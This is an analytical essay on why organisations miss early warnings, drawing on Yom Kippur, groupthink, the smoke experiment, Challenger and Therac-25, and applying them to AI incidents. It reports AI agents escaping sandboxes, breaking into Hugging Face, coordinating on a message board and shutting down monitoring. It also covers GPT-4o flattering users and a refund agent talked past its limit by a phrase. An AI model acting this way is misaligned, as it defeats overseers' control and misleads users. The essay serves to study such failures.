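Israel received many warnings that autumn. In late September King Hussein of Jordan told Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, that Egypt and Syria were planning an attack. Field observations and aerial photographs showed both armies in emergency positions along the borders. Israel also received reports that Egyptian soldiers had permission to break the Ramadan fast. On the night of 4 October it intercepted news that the families of Soviet advisers were leaving Syria. Military intelligence collected all of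 this and reported much of it to its superiors, but still rated the probability of war as low.

Israel had planted listening devices in Egypt, known as the "special means of collection", to pick up signs of an imminent attack. Zeira later told the official inquiry that these devices were his "insurance in case the analysts are wrong". But they ran on batteries, and using them risked exposing them. By most historians' accounts, Zeira refused to switch them on earlier because he did not expect an attack, although he disputes this. They ran for only a few hours in the last days before the war and picked up nothing unusual, which reassured Israel's leaders.

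Late on 5 October, Ashraf Marwan, a highly placed Egyptian source, told the head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that war would begin the next day. His warning came only about half a day before the attack, and Israel's leaders did not approve a reserve call-up until the morning of 6 October, a few hours before the fighting began. Zeira still doubted that war was certain.

Bar-Joseph and Kruglanski interpret this record as evidence of freezing. They support this interpretation with descriptions of how the two officers normally worked. Both had a decisive, authoritarian manner and little patience for long, open discussions, and Bandman resisted changes to anything he had written.

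Bar-Joseph later developed remedies with the political scientist Rose McDermott, summed up in the title of their 2008 article, "Change the Analyst and Not the System". They would choose and train intelligence officers partly on psychological grounds, and keep leaders from relying on a small closed circle of advisers. They are sceptical of reorganising agencies after each failure, although Israel did reorganise and added a unit to challenge its own estimates. But choosing open-minded people has a drawback, because people comfortable with uncertainty may also take longer to decide. On 5 July 2026, OpenAI's responders quickly settled on "hijacked server" and took the server offline, which was useful even though their answer was incomplete.

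### Was it the officers' personalities?

Bar-Joseph and Kruglanski inferred Zeira's and Bandman's need for closure from their conduct and from colleagues' memories, most of them recorded after people knew how badly the forecast had failed. Neither man had taken a need-for-closure questionnaire, which did not exist until 1994. If rejecting warnings is part of the evidence for the trait, the trait cannot also explain the rejection. The officers' working habits are better evidence, but knowing about the disaster may have led colleagues to remember them as more arrogant than they were.

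Bar-Joseph and McDermott extended the argument to Joseph Stalin and the American general Douglas MacArthur in their 2017 book *Intelligence Success and Failure*. The reviews in *Roundtable 10-15* (Jervis, Dahl and colleagues, 2018) were mostly admiring, but one reviewer, Joshua Rovner, could not tell what evidence would prove the theory wrong. Stalin ignored warnings of the German invasion in June 1941 but used intelligence well before the battle of Moscow that autumn, a change the book attributes to a new fear of being wrong. Rovner wrote that if Stalin had failed again, the book could have blamed the same personality as before. Erik Dahl similarly complained that the evidence that Stalin had learned is mostly that he behaved differently.

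Bar-Joseph's best reply is that people with the same information reached different conclusions. Yoel Ben-Porat, who commanded Israel's signals intelligence unit, was alarmed by the evidence that Zeira dismissed. Bar-Joseph argues that a shortage of signals or an excess of noise can't account for this, so he looks to how each man processed the evidence. The disagreement does count against a purely informational explanation, but Zeira and Ben-Porat differed in more than temperament. Zeira was responsible for the official estimate and had just earned credit for making the same estimate in the spring. Other officers who expected war, in the navy and in the command facing Syria, had less access to secret sources and may have judged better because they did not depend on those sources.

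The spring forecast is also a problem for the theory. Zeira presumably had the same personality and the same assumption in May as in October, and in May he was right. So a high need for closure explains, at most, why someone would be slow to change their mind. Whether the belief is wrong depends on events, in this case Sadat's change of plan. Jervis admits in his introduction that he, like most scholars, had studied failures without comparing them with successes. A fair test would have to include closed-minded officers whose forecasts turned out to be right.

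Several rival explanations fit the same facts. Rovner suggests "victory fever", since Stalin, MacArthur and Zeira had each recently succeeded, and McDermott's reply singles out this idea as promising. Almost everyone becomes more confident in a rule after it has worked, which is reasonable within limits. Another reviewer, Keren Yarhi-Milo, points to wishful thinking and to an Israeli military culture that prized an officer's personal judgement. Historians also blame Egyptian deception, military intelligence's near-monopoly over national estimates, and its rivalry with Mossad.

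Wishful thinking is the hardest of these to separate from the need for closure. Zeira had staked his reputation on his prediction that there would be no war, which gave him a reason to want one particular answer. To show a need for closure in the strict sense, Bar-Joseph and Kruglanski would need evidence that he held just as firmly to conclusions that didn't benefit him.

Events later in the war modestly support the emphasis on individuals. On 12 October, Mossad officials passed their chief a warning of a new Egyptian offensive during his meeting with Meir. Israel prepared for the offensive and defeated it. By then Meir was listening to people outside her usual circle, including officers who disagreed with Zeira. But as the reviewer Jeffrey Friedman notes, it is also easier to believe that an enemy will attack when a war is already under way.

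### An on-call engineer before a deadline

Suppose an engineer is on call the night before a release and gets an alert at two in the morning that a test machine has contacted an unfamiliar address. The cause could be a routine software update or an AI agent that has escaped its sandbox.

Kruglanski's theory predicts that the deadline will make the engineer easier to persuade if they have no idea what is happening. They would accept either "that's probably the updater" or "that's an escape" from a colleague. If they have already decided that it is the updater, the deadline should make them harder to persuade, and a second alert an hour later will look like more updating. Kossowska and colleagues' work adds an exception. An engineer who has no ready explanation, considers the alert important and can't close it without giving a cause may investigate more thoroughly than a relaxed colleague would.

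A company could test this in a drill. It would send many engineers the same ambiguous alert and give half of them a deadline, chosen at random. Some engineers would first receive a well-supported explanation, harmless for some and hostile for others, and the rest would receive none. A colleague would then argue for a different explanation, or for one of the two if the engineer had none. The possible causes of a late response predict different results:

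| Cause | Effect of the deadline on engineers with an explanation | Effect on engineers without one |
|---|---|---|
| Need for closure | They keep it more often, whether it is harmless or hostile | They accept the colleague's view more readily, whichever it is |
| Wanting the release to go ahead | They keep the harmless one and drop the hostile one | They accept only a harmless view more readily |
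| Too little mental capacity | Much the same as for need for closure | Much the same as for need for closure |

To distinguish need for closure from a lack of capacity, the company could tell some engineers that a panel would review their reasoning. Fear of being wrong lowers the need for closure, so the review should make people under a deadline more open to the colleague's argument. If they are overloaded instead, the review should help much less. The company could also compare engineers' behavior in the drill with their scores on the revised questionnaire, taken weeks earlier.

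Records of a real incident would be weaker evidence, but they would support the theory if they showed that an engineer wrote down a cause within minutes, then noticed contrary evidence and explained it away. Notes in which staff listed several possible causes, or asked who had the authority to stop the run, would point to another reason for the delay. OpenAI has not published the notes behind its on-call staff's advice of 27 June that the run could continue, so there is no basis for saying that a need for closure affected them. Staff can also dismiss an alert after a careful look because most alerts like it have been harmless.

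## Groupthink and silence in groups

A colleague can correct someone who has settled on a wrong answer too early, but only by speaking up. The psychologist Irving Janis wanted to know why capable people often stay silent. In April 1961 the CIA landed a brigade of Cuban exiles at Cuba's Bay of Pigs, where Fidel Castro's forces quickly defeated them. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *A brief history of groupthink*, Janis could not see how President Kennedy and his advisers had been "taken in by such a stupid, patchwork plan". He attributed this to groupthink, in which members of a close group want agreement so much that they stop judging their options realistically.

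### Janis's chain from conditions to bad decisions

Janis's theory is a causal chain that starts with the conditions a group works under. The most important is cohesion, meaning that members like each other and value belonging to the group. The others in his first version were insulation from outside opinion, a leader who promotes a preferred plan, and no methodical way of making decisions. According to Esser's (1998) research review, *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, Janis later added three more conditions, which are that members think alike, face high stress from an outside threat, and have low self-esteem.

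In *Groupthink*, Janis expects eight symptoms under these conditions. Members feel invulnerable, explain warnings away, take their own morality for granted and underestimate their opponents. They press doubters to fall in line and keep their own doubts to themselves, so everyone mistakes silence for agreement. Some become "mindguards", who keep unwelcome information from the leader. The group then decides badly. It considers few options, does not reconsider its preferred option when new risks emerge, fails to consult its own experts and makes no plan for setbacks.

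Janis finds most of this chain in the Bay of Pigs decision. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on Kennedy's staff, objected strongly in a memorandum to the president and Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, but in the meetings he asked only "a few timid questions". Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, took him aside at a birthday party and told him not to push his objections further, because the president had made up his mind. Rusk never passed on the objections of three officials outside the group. The president asked more sceptical questions than anyone, but he let the CIA's representatives rebut each doubt as it came up. When he polled the group at the crucial meeting, he did not call on Schlesinger. None of the advisers questioned the CIA's assumption that obsolete bombers could destroy Castro's air force.

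Janis also applied the theory to Pearl Harbor. When Admiral Kimmel's intelligence chief told him that the navy had lost radio contact with Japan's aircraft carriers, Kimmel joked that they might be rounding Diamond Head, a headland near Honolulu. Janis saw laughing at a danger signal as a sign of groupthink. But the joke sounds reckless only to someone who knows where the carriers were, and Wohlstetter's explanation, that the signals were lost in noise, could apply even to a group that was working well.

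Janis insisted that groupthink is mostly sincere, meaning that members come to believe in the plan and don't merely fear punishment for opposing it. The Bay of Pigs, his own best case, fits this badly, because Schlesinger never believed in the invasion and later "bitterly reproached" himself for keeping quiet. When Clark McCauley re-examined Janis's cases in 1989, he concluded that the consensus in two of them, the Bay of Pigs and the escalation in Vietnam, partly reflected public agreement without private agreement. This matters for early warnings because asking advisers in private might draw a warning from those who only pretend to agree, but not from those who have sincerely dismissed the danger.

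### Which links hold up

Of the causes of groupthink that Janis proposed, cohesion has the weakest support from tests. Esser reviewed eleven laboratory studies, several of which created cohesion by grouping friends together, offering a prize to the best group, or telling strangers that their personalities matched. Most found weak effects or none, and some found the reverse of what Janis predicted. In a 1985 experiment by Carrie Leana, members of less cohesive groups censored themselves more than members of cohesive ones. Brian Mullen and colleagues combined nine studies in 1994 and found no overall relationship between cohesion and decision quality, although cohesion may worsen decisions in large groups held together mainly by personal liking.

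An hour in a laboratory may not produce the loyalty of a president's inner circle, but Philip Tetlock and colleagues also found only weak support for cohesion as a cause in a 1992 study of real decisions. They used histories of the period to rate how groups behaved in ten cases against a standard set of statements, then compared the ratings with ideal profiles of groupthink and of careful decision-making. The five decisions Janis had classed as bad matched the groupthink profile, and the two he had classed as good matched the profile of careful decision-making. In a statistical model of the causes, faults in a group's structure and procedures were strongly linked to the pursuit of agreement, while cohesion and a stressful situation were only weakly linked to it.

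The match with Janis's own verdicts is weaker evidence than it seems, because the historians knew how each decision had turned out and may have described the groups accordingly. Still, the ratings did not simply follow the outcomes, and a careful group can also make a decision that ends in disaster. The 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran failed, and Janis had suggested it as a likely case of groupthink, but it did not fit the pattern.

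The evidence about leaders is better. In a 1977 experiment by Matie Flowers, groups with directive leaders used less of the available information and proposed fewer solutions. In Leana's study, groups tended to adopt a directive leader's solution when the leader stated it early, although members privately agreed with it less. *Testing the groupthink model* similarly reports that groups whose leaders promoted their own solution discussed fewer facts and decided faster. Members' tendency to conform made no detectable difference. However, one study found that groups with such leaders considered more alternatives.

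Methodical procedures also seem to help, though the evidence is thinner. Esser describes an analysis of the jury in the carmaker John DeLorean's 1984 drug trial. Most of Janis's conditions for groupthink were present, but the jurors worked methodically and showed no symptoms of it. Accountability may help too. Groups told that they would have to answer for their decisions found it harder to agree and took fewer risks, although a follow-up found similar effects only among men.

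Critics disagree about whether what remains is still Janis's theory. Aldag and Fuller's *Beyond Fiasco* (1993) proposed replacing it with a general model of group problem-solving, and argued that a study supports groupthink only if it finds the whole set of conditions and symptoms. Esser thinks a partial set can be enough, as with a medical syndrome. This looser standard makes the theory easier to apply but harder to refute. Aldag later wrote in *The Psychologist* that people hold at least four views of what "groupthink" means. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, found that after almost 40 years researchers had adequately tested only a few of the model's 24 variables. Esser calls the research "alive and well" because of the ideas it has prompted, not because it has confirmed the theory.

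People now commonly blame groupthink for failures of all kinds. In 2005 a presidential commission blamed "'groupthink' on an international scale" for the belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Intelligence services in several countries are hardly a cohesive group, so the commission can't have meant much more than that they all made the same mistake.

### Pluralistic ignorance and the smoke-filled room

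People can also keep quiet without any loyalty to a group or its leader. In pluralistic ignorance, each person is privately worried but takes the others' calm as evidence that nothing is wrong. Stephen Gerras, a retired colonel who taught at the US Army War College, told the Yale magazine that army officers call this "the bus to Abilene". The phrase comes from a story about a Texas family that takes a trip nobody wants because each member thinks the others want to go. An officer who suspects this is happening in a meeting can use the phrase to stop the discussion.

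In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley tested how people respond to a possible emergency. Participants filled in questionnaires in a room while white smoke came through a vent, according to an online textbook from CNM, a college in New Mexico. Of the participants who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When a participant sat with two actors who ignored it, only 10% did. When three real participants sat together, someone reported the smoke in three of eight groups.

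The last result is surprising because any of the three group members could have reported the smoke. If each had been as likely to do so as a person alone, about 98% of groups would have reported it (1 − 0.25³), but only 38% did. Eight groups is a small sample, but even if only half of all lone people would report smoke, 88% of groups should have done so.

Psychologists explain the silence in different ways. Latané and Darley favoured the explanation that people saw others stay calm and so did not think the smoke was dangerous. Those who stayed tended to say afterwards that they had thought it was something else. But they may have been embarrassed to look frightened, and too embarrassed to admit that later. They may also have left the problem to someone else. An organisation would need a different remedy for each cause. Telling people how many colleagues are privately worried should help if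 they misread each other's calm, but people who fear embarrassment need a way to raise an alarm without looking foolish.

The effect has limits. In a 2019 study of security-camera footage, discussed on the podcast Skeptoid, bystanders usually intervened in public conflicts. A street fight is easier to recognise than smoke that might be steam, and a busy street has more people who might help. Early warnings of AI incidents are usually hard to recognise, like the smoke.

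### A warning that only one person holds

Members of a group may be willing to talk but still leave out the fact that matters. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and the other two had four each. In some groups, every member read everything. In others, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, with a different two for each person. Those groups could still have put together all the information by talking, and the experimenters had told them that their information might differ.

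When all members had read all the information, 83% of 18 groups chose candidate A. When the information was divided among them, only 18% of 38 groups did. In one version with divided information, the descriptions favoured candidate B, and discussion raised support for this wrong choice from 61% of individuals to 75%.

Stasser and Titus give two reasons why groups can miss facts that only one member knows. People bring up facts that support what they already prefer, and a fact that everyone knows has more chances to come up. Suppose each person in a group of three independently has a 40% chance of mentioning each fact they know. A fact known to one person comes up 40% of the time, but a fact known to all three comes up 1 − 0.6³, or 78% of the time.

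The invented retailer from earlier shows how this can hide a warning. Suppose a clerk, a customer service manager and an engineer had met on 9 March to decide whether to switch off the refund agent. All three would have known two reasons to leave it on: it handled most refunds, and it had made only one payment over the limit. Each would also have known one reason to switch it off.

| Who | What only this person knows |
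|---|---|
| Clerk | The customer typed an odd phrase just before the €340 payment |
| Customer service manager | Another customer has asked whether the same phrase works |
| Engineer | Nothing outside the agent enforces the limit |

Each of these facts looks like a curiosity on its own, but together they mean that anyone can take any amount of money and that word is getting out. If the three people give every fact equal weight, each comes to the meeting with two reasons to leave the agent on and one to stop it. A majority will change its mind only if all three mention their private facts, which happens in 0.4³, or about 6%, of such meetings. In another 29%, exactly two mention theirs, so only the third person knows all three facts.

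Later experiments support the explanation and suggest a possible remedy. In *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three chose between two professors for a teaching award. They spent more of the discussion on shared facts, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* suggests that groups may overlook less if they believe a question has a provable answer. "What caused this payment?" might therefore be a better item for the retailer's agenda than "Are we comfortable leaving it on?"

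Stasser and Titus had also expected disagreement to help groups see the merits of A, the right choice. In a second version with divided information, they gave half of each group reasons to prefer B and the other half reasons to prefer C. Only 12% of these groups chose A. Across both versions, all seven groups that chose A with divided information had at least two members who favoured A from the start.

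An experiment by Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, gives another reason not to blame cohesion for silence in groups. Groups tried to identify the culprit in a crime. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues. When different people held the critical clues, groups that included people who knew each other did better because they pooled what they knew. A team of friends may therefore be the better choice when different people hold parts of a warning.

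### Is there a fire alarm for advanced AI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), built his essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) on the smoke experiment. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Yudkowsky argues that people in the smoky room hold back because they fear looking foolish, not because they doubt there is a fire. He thinks a fire alarm solves this problem, even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has too, so anyone can leave without losing face.

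Yudkowsky then argues that AGI will have no such alarm, because people do not agree on any sign that would make it respectable to act, and probably will not until very late. According to the passage in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), people who know this can either act without an alarm or fail to act until it is too late to help much.

*What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* distinguishes a fire alarm from a "warning shot", such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory. A fire alarm would be an achievement that people had agreed beforehand to treat as the sign that AGI was near. Chess, Go and the Turing test were all candidates at some point, but AI passed each without any such agreement. The page's example is a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI models reached that standard in 2025, and the debate continued without people treating it as an alarm. Yudkowsky's prediction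 that there would be no agreed alarm has held up well.

Katja Grace (2021), of the research project AI Impacts, accepts that shame about showing fear probably makes people less cautious but rejects the rest of the argument. Real fire alarms do not reliably get people to leave. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, participants who sat with actors stayed even though an alarm was ringing. Ten people died in a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Britain, all of them in the restaurant, where some diners had apparently wanted to finish their meals. Grace thinks alarms help mainly by giving a nervous person something to point to besides their own judgement. Many kinds of evidence can do that to some degree, including a survey of experts or a striking demonstration of a new model.

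Grace believes that people usually escape danger as evidence accumulates, discussion becomes more urgent, and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early. Social pressure slows this process but doesn't stop it. She therefore thinks people can act at any point and should correct for the bias towards looking calm. She admits that the process does not look "obviously up to the challenge".

Some of Grace's evidence is weak. She quotes tweets from people ignoring fire alarms, but people who leave a building in an orderly way rarely tweet about it. The smoke experiment supports her better, because three of the eight groups did report the smoke, which is a slow response but not paralysis. The students also had only minutes, whereas people have argued about AI for years, some of them for a living. Yudkowsky's strongest remaining point is that accumulating evidence is enough only if the danger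 leaves people enough time to discuss it.

### How well these explanations fit 2026

The July break-in at Hugging Face fits that definition of a warning shot almost exactly. The response has looked more like Grace's account than Yudkowsky's. OpenAI changed its practices in several steps, and no single event had to persuade everyone first. But most of these changes came after agents had broken into another company, so they are poor evidence that gradual learning would work for a danger that allows no second attempt.

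The fear of looking foolish explains little of what is known about events inside OpenAI. The alert of 27 June was an actual alarm, and the on-call staff investigated it, unlike the students who sat through the smoke. Two employees also emailed executives about monitoring. Others may have kept similar worries to themselves because their colleagues seemed calm or because they feared giving superiors bad news, but nothing published shows this.

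Unshared information fits the restart of 7 July much better. Some staff knew about the agents' message board, but the leaders did not. If someone who had seen the board helped decide on the restart and did not mention it, the meeting went wrong much as Stasser and Titus would predict. If no such person was there, a better discussion would not have helped, and OpenAI needed to get the report to the right people.

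Groupthink is the cause with the least evidence, because OpenAI has published nothing about how its leaders discussed the tests. Executives did show staff which answer they preferred when they replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible. The leadership experiments suggest that people who know their leader's preference bring up fewer facts against it, but the exchange is undated and may have had no bearing on the July decisions.

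Investigators could distinguish between these explanations by finding out what each person knew, and how worried they were, before they talked to the others. If many people were privately worried, that would suggest pluralistic ignorance. If one worried person had a fact that nobody else had, that would suggest the group failed to pool information. If everyone knew the facts and was sincerely unconcerned, discussion may have made the group confident, or each member may already have settled on the same harmless explanation and stopped considering others.

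## Misreading what a warning sign means

People can share everything they know about a warning sign and still misjudge what it means. They may mistake it for a familiar fault, or feel reassured because earlier signs like it were not followed by incidents. They may also trust a good test result over an expert's unease.

### The familiar heading

Whoever receives a report has to classify it, and the classification affects who works on it, what counts as a repair and when the file can close. The invented retailer's engineers could accurately log the €340 refund as a payment bug or as "customers can talk the agent into breaking its rules". If they choose the first, they will add a check on the amount and close the file. If they choose the second, they will also review everything else the agent has permission to do, such as changing delivery addresses.

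The Therac-25, a hospital radiation machine, gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987, and several died. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the manufacturer could not reproduce the fault but suspected a switch that reported the position of the machine's turntable. It redesigned that part and announced that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. Software errors, which the redesign did not fix, caused later overdoses. The software had seemed reliable because much of it came from an earlier model, but that model also had hardware locks that prevented overdoses when the software failed.

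Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed these events in 1993. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws on their study and concludes that overconfidence in the design and poor risk assessment by operators and regulators led people to ignore or discount the incidents.

OpenAI's repair of its hijacked server in July 2026 was a similar mistake, because it fixed the server and left the agents' behaviour alone.

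*Will there be warning shots?*, from the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues for halting frontier AI development, claims that AI companies normally respond to a misbehaving model by just retraining it until the behaviour becomes rare, because nobody understands a model's workings well enough to find the cause. It contrasts this with NASA's response to the 1967 fire that killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts. Engineers traced the probable cause to a wire with worn insulation near a leaky cooling line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. The claim about AI companies goes a bit too far, since OpenAI did find a plausible cause for the flattery problem described below. But a developer who retrains a model without knowing the cause can't easily tell whether the problem has gone or has only become harder to see.

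### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued against launching Challenger the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints would fail in the cold. Managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts.

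According to Vice, a presidential commission found that NASA managers had known as early as 1977 that the O-rings performed poorly at low temperatures. Engineers had also found damaged seals after earlier launches.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why NASA kept flying despite damage to seals. In a 1996 book, she called the process the normalisation of deviance, meaning the gradual acceptance of rule-breaking or abnormal results because nothing bad has yet followed. The design did not allow for any erosion of the seals. When a seal came back eroded, engineers recognised a risk, reviewed the evidence, judged that enough of a safety margin remained, and cleared the next flight. They came to expect this damage, so when worse damage appeared, they had to stretch the limit only a little further. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, add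 that engineers once had to show that a launch was safe, but by 1986 those who wanted to stop a launch had to show that it was unsafe.

Vaughan argued that managers sincerely believed the Challenger launch was safe, and she rejected the theory that they knowingly gambled with the astronauts' lives. In her account, the decisions that led to the launch had gone through the proper procedures, so an auditor looking for broken rules might have found little to report.

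The successful flights were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Challenger's last launch came after 24 shuttle missions. If each mission had carried a 5% chance of disaster, there would still have been a 29% chance of all 24 succeeding (0.95²⁴). Almost none of that experience applied to a freezing morning, because the coldest earlier launch had been at about 12°C, and it had produced some of the worst seal damage.

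The evidence linking cold to seal damage was less clear at the time than this account suggests. A launch at about 24°C had also damaged seals, so some managers doubted that temperature was the cause. Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers, later testified that he could not quantify his concern when asked, and knew only that colder was worse.

Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of normalised deviance in all five industries it covered (oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail). No one knows how often normalised deviance ends in disaster. They chose Challenger and their other cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they concede that such cases show only how the process works.

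### The near-miss experiments

Vaughan's account depends on people drawing comfort from events that could have gone badly, which experiments can test directly. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose mission, depending on the version, succeeded, failed, or escaped failure partly by chance. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and both ratings differed clearly from the rating after the failure.

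A second set of studies tested how near misses affect people's decisions. In one, Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same data on failures, but gave one group an extra paragraph about past near misses. That group was more likely to choose the riskier option. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. A manager who asks staff to estimate that probability may therefore miss their complacency.

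Feeling safer after a near miss can be reasonable, since surviving one is some evidence that the danger is smaller than it looked. But a near miss is also evidence that the danger is real. Suppose a team believes that an agent escapes its sandbox in 1 run in 1,000 and that half of all escapes cause harm, so 1 run in 2,000 (0.05%) causes harm. In the next 100 runs, three agents escape and none causes harm. A manager who counts only harm sees a clean record, but the escape rate now looks more like 3 in 100. Even if the team cuts its estimate of harm per escape from a half to a fifth, the risk per run is 0.03 × 0.2, or 0.6%, which is 12 times the team's original estimate.

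How people describe a near miss also affects how much risk they take afterwards. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied a household facing a hurricane, a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People took more risks if they saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. In an AI incident report, "the agent reached the internet and we closed the route" would probably reassure readers, while "the agent was on the internet for three hours and stopped only because its run ended" would probably worry them, though both could describe the same event.

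Expertise does not seem to remove the effect. Newswise reports that in a related study, both members of the public and experts in risk and natural disasters bought less insurance if they had experienced a near miss. The evidence that people more often find near misses reassuring than alarming is not quite clear-cut, although an article published by AIHA, a body for workplace health specialists, calls it "unequivocal". Rosoff, Cui and John (2013), in *Heuristics and biases in cyber security dilemmas*, found that people who had been through a near miss chose safer responses when the experimenters described the options in terms of gains. Most of these studies also use imagined situations, in which a wrong choice causes no real loss.

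Records from real missions suggest that leaders can change how staff interpret a near miss. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports on a study of anomalies on unmanned NASA missions from 1989 to 2010, which found that the agency recognised near misses more often when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project. This is a correlation, but it is some evidence that complacency after a lucky escape can be avoided.

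### Escapes that staff had seen before

After the July 2026 incident, an unnamed OpenAI employee told TIME that models had escaped from sandboxes before, that "we always try to patch them", and that nobody could patch everything a creative AI might do. The remark, quoted in The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, is the most direct evidence that OpenAI's staff had become habituated to escapes, reacting less strongly because escapes kept happening.

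The speaker's account is still weak evidence. It supports the claims that there had been earlier escapes and that the usual response was a patch. It doesn't show whether anyone also investigated the causes, how serious the escapes were, or whether the speaker was close to the decisions made in June and July. The speaker sounds worried about patching, and a fully habituated person would not. Hindsight may also have made the pattern look clearer.

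Other reporting is consistent with habituation but doesn't prove it. According to The Decoder, Reuters found that models had shut down monitoring systems in earlier tests, and the tests produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up. OpenAI replied that the reports contained "several inaccuracies" but gave no examples. But OpenAI also said it had stopped another internal deployment that escaped its sandbox the day before the incident became public, so at least some escapes still led it to stop a system.

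OpenAI's records could settle the question. If staff had become habituated, they would have given successive alerts about similar escapes lower severity ratings, slower reviews and shorter notes. If they had instead learned which escapes were harmless, they should have recorded the reasons in their notes and still reacted strongly to a new kind of escape.

### Do AI developers repeat the errors of Challenger and Therac-25?

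Two papers published in 2026 argue that AI companies are making the mistakes that preceded these disasters. Kroll and colleagues think developers wrongly treat AI as too new for the lessons of older industries to apply. They mainly object that developers take good scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of a model, as proof that a whole system is safe. A score describes one component under test conditions, but accidents often come from how components and people interact.

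Barkett and colleagues argue that when a company releases a model and nothing terrible happens, people take this as support for both the model and the tests it passed, which makes it harder to ask for stricter tests of the next model. They recommend treating earlier releases as "precedent rather than proof" and requiring fresh evidence for each new generation. This recommendation seems right even if the rest of their argument is wrong because, much as a launch in freezing weather differed from one in mild weather, a more capable model differs from its predecessor in exactly the ways that matter for safety.

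The paper is less convincing on whether AI companies have already drifted. It presents the Hugging Face incident as proof that the concern is no longer hypothetical, but an escape shows only that a safeguard failed. Showing drift would require evidence that OpenAI had gradually stopped applying an earlier, stricter standard. The paper acknowledges that "consistency is not proof", that the same facts could reflect companies learning under difficult conditions, and that AI developers are much more aware of such risks than NASA or Boeing were.

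Barkett and colleagues suggest distinguishing drift from learning by comparing successive versions of each company's safety policies with events at the time. Changes that follow new safety findings would point to learning, and looser rules that follow a competitor's move would point to drift.

### The GPT-4o release of April 2025

OpenAI has described one case in which it had a mild warning from experts and good test results, and went with the test results. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's earlier statement,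 *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

Before the release, the model went through several checks:

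| Check | What it measured | What OpenAI reported | Could it have caught sycophancy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good results | Not reliably, since none tracked it specifically |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects like suicide | No problem mentioned | Probably not |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences between answers, and usage | Users seemed to like the model | No, because people often like flattery |
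| Expert testers | How the model felt to use | Some said it felt "slightly off" | Yes, though only vaguely |

The testers were experienced model designers who talked to the new model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". None explicitly reported sycophancy. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, which may have been the same problem described in more familiar terms. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

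OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few subjective remarks, and it launched the update because users in the trial had responded well. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The first repair came about three days after the release began, but the response lag started earlier, with the testers' remarks, which OpenAI does not date.

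OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call". Willison wrote the same day that the biggest mistake seemed to be trusting automated tests and the user trial over the vibe checks.

The user trial deserved less weight than it got. A sycophantic model and a good one would probably both do well in a trial that asks people what they like, so a good result hardly helps to tell them apart. The trial also shared a weakness with the training, since both relied partly on users' ratings. Kroll and colleagues describe a similar error in an American healthcare model meant to find the sickest patients. Its developers were worried about racial bias, but they used past spending on care to measure how ill people were. Less money had been spent on Black patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs.

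Even so, "slightly off" was a weak reason to block a release. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had made similar remarks about updates that turned out fine, and we now read the remark knowing what was wrong with the model. But OpenAI could have followed up without cancelling the launch, by asking the testers for examples of answers that felt wrong and then checking how often the model agreed with users who were mistaken. This would have been an obvious test, because OpenAI already knew that sycophancy was a risk.

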